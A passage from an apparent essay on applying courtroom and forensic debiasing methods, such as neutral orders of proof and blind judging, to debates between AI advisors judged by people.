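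Critics replied that the expanded method would exclude irrelevant facts, and that participants, unlike real experts, had learned the correct score before giving their final judgment. Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) answer in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* that psychologists often have to decide what is relevant themselves, so exclusion isn't always possible. They gave everyone the correct score so that all participants had the same starting point. Their result suggests that an early written judgment offers weak protection if the judge can freely depart from it later, though it does not refute the whole method.

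Withholding information can also do harm. In a letter to a forensic science journal, Freeman and Strömmer (2021) criticise the pathologist who, to avoid bias, declined to watch the video of George Floyd's arrest before examining his body. They argue that the circumstances of a death in custody are an essential starting point. They suggest imagining the same facts with different people and asking whether the conclusion would change. An organisation could run a version of this test on practice debates by swapping the advisors' names for half the judges to see whether the names influence the verdicts.

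### A neutral order of proof

Spottswood proposes giving the choice of order at trial to someone who represents neither side. The proposal assumes that American trials usually favour whoever speaks first, which is the opposite of what most of the recent mock trials found. It has three main parts:

- A neutral person, such as the judge in a jury trial, replaces the two opening statements with a "statement of the dispute" that sets out what the sides agree and disagree about.
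- Neutral background witnesses testify before strongly partisan ones.
- In civil cases, a coin toss decides which side calls the first partisan witness, and the sides then alternate. In criminal cases, the defendant has the first opportunity.

The two sides could agree on a different order, and a court could overrule a neutral person who was clearly unfair. Spottswood rejects a completely random order of witnesses because it would make the story hard to follow, and chance would still favour one side in some trials. Giving one side the first word and the other the last doesn't reliably treat them equally either, because primacy and recency may not be equally strong.

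The statement of the dispute would be easy to adapt to AI debate. A person or a third AI system could write a short account of the question and the agreed facts, and both advisors could check it. The first speaker would then no longer introduce the whole case, which may have been an advantage in Liu and colleagues' mysteries. But the writer would become another source of bias, and even a neutral summary has to mention one answer first.

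Spottswood mentions a colleague's idea of splitting the jury, presenting the case to each half in a different order, and bringing the halves together to decide. This would be very expensive in a trial with live witnesses, but would cost almost nothing in a written debate with a transcript.

Spottswood had not tested the proposal and suggested trying it in a few randomly chosen court districts. Such an experiment could measure costs and changes in who wins, but not accuracy, because anyone who reviews a verdict also has to learn the facts in some order. Debates on questions with known answers avoid this problem because the verdict can be checked against the answer.

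### The value of an advisor's track record

Hiding an advisor's identity also hides its track record. Suppose a judge who reads the arguments without names is right 60% of the time, and one advisor has been right in 70% of its past disagreements with the other. If the two kinds of evidence are independent, the judge should be 78% confident when the arguments and the track record favor the same advisor. When they conflict, the advisor with the better record is still right 61% of the time. The judge would do best to side with that advisor every time, which raises accuracy to 70% but means that reading the arguments never changes the judge's choice.

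An advisor's track record helps the judge find the true answer only if the advisors choose their own answers. If a coin toss assigns the sides, as in many experiments and training runs, the record shows only which system argues better, so hiding the names removes no evidence about which answer is true.

When the advisors' track records are informative, an organisation can borrow from linear sequential unmasking and collect two verdicts. The judge first writes down a verdict and a confidence level without seeing the advisors' names or track records, then sees both and may revise the verdict. Developers would use only the first verdict as a training reward, so that a system cannot win on reputation, while whoever has to act on the answer could use the second.

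A judge who reads many debates may learn to tell the advisors apart even with the names removed, because AI systems have recognisable habits of wording and layout. The organisation can check by asking judges, after they vote, to guess which advisor wrote each text. If they guess correctly much more than half the time, the judging was not really blind.
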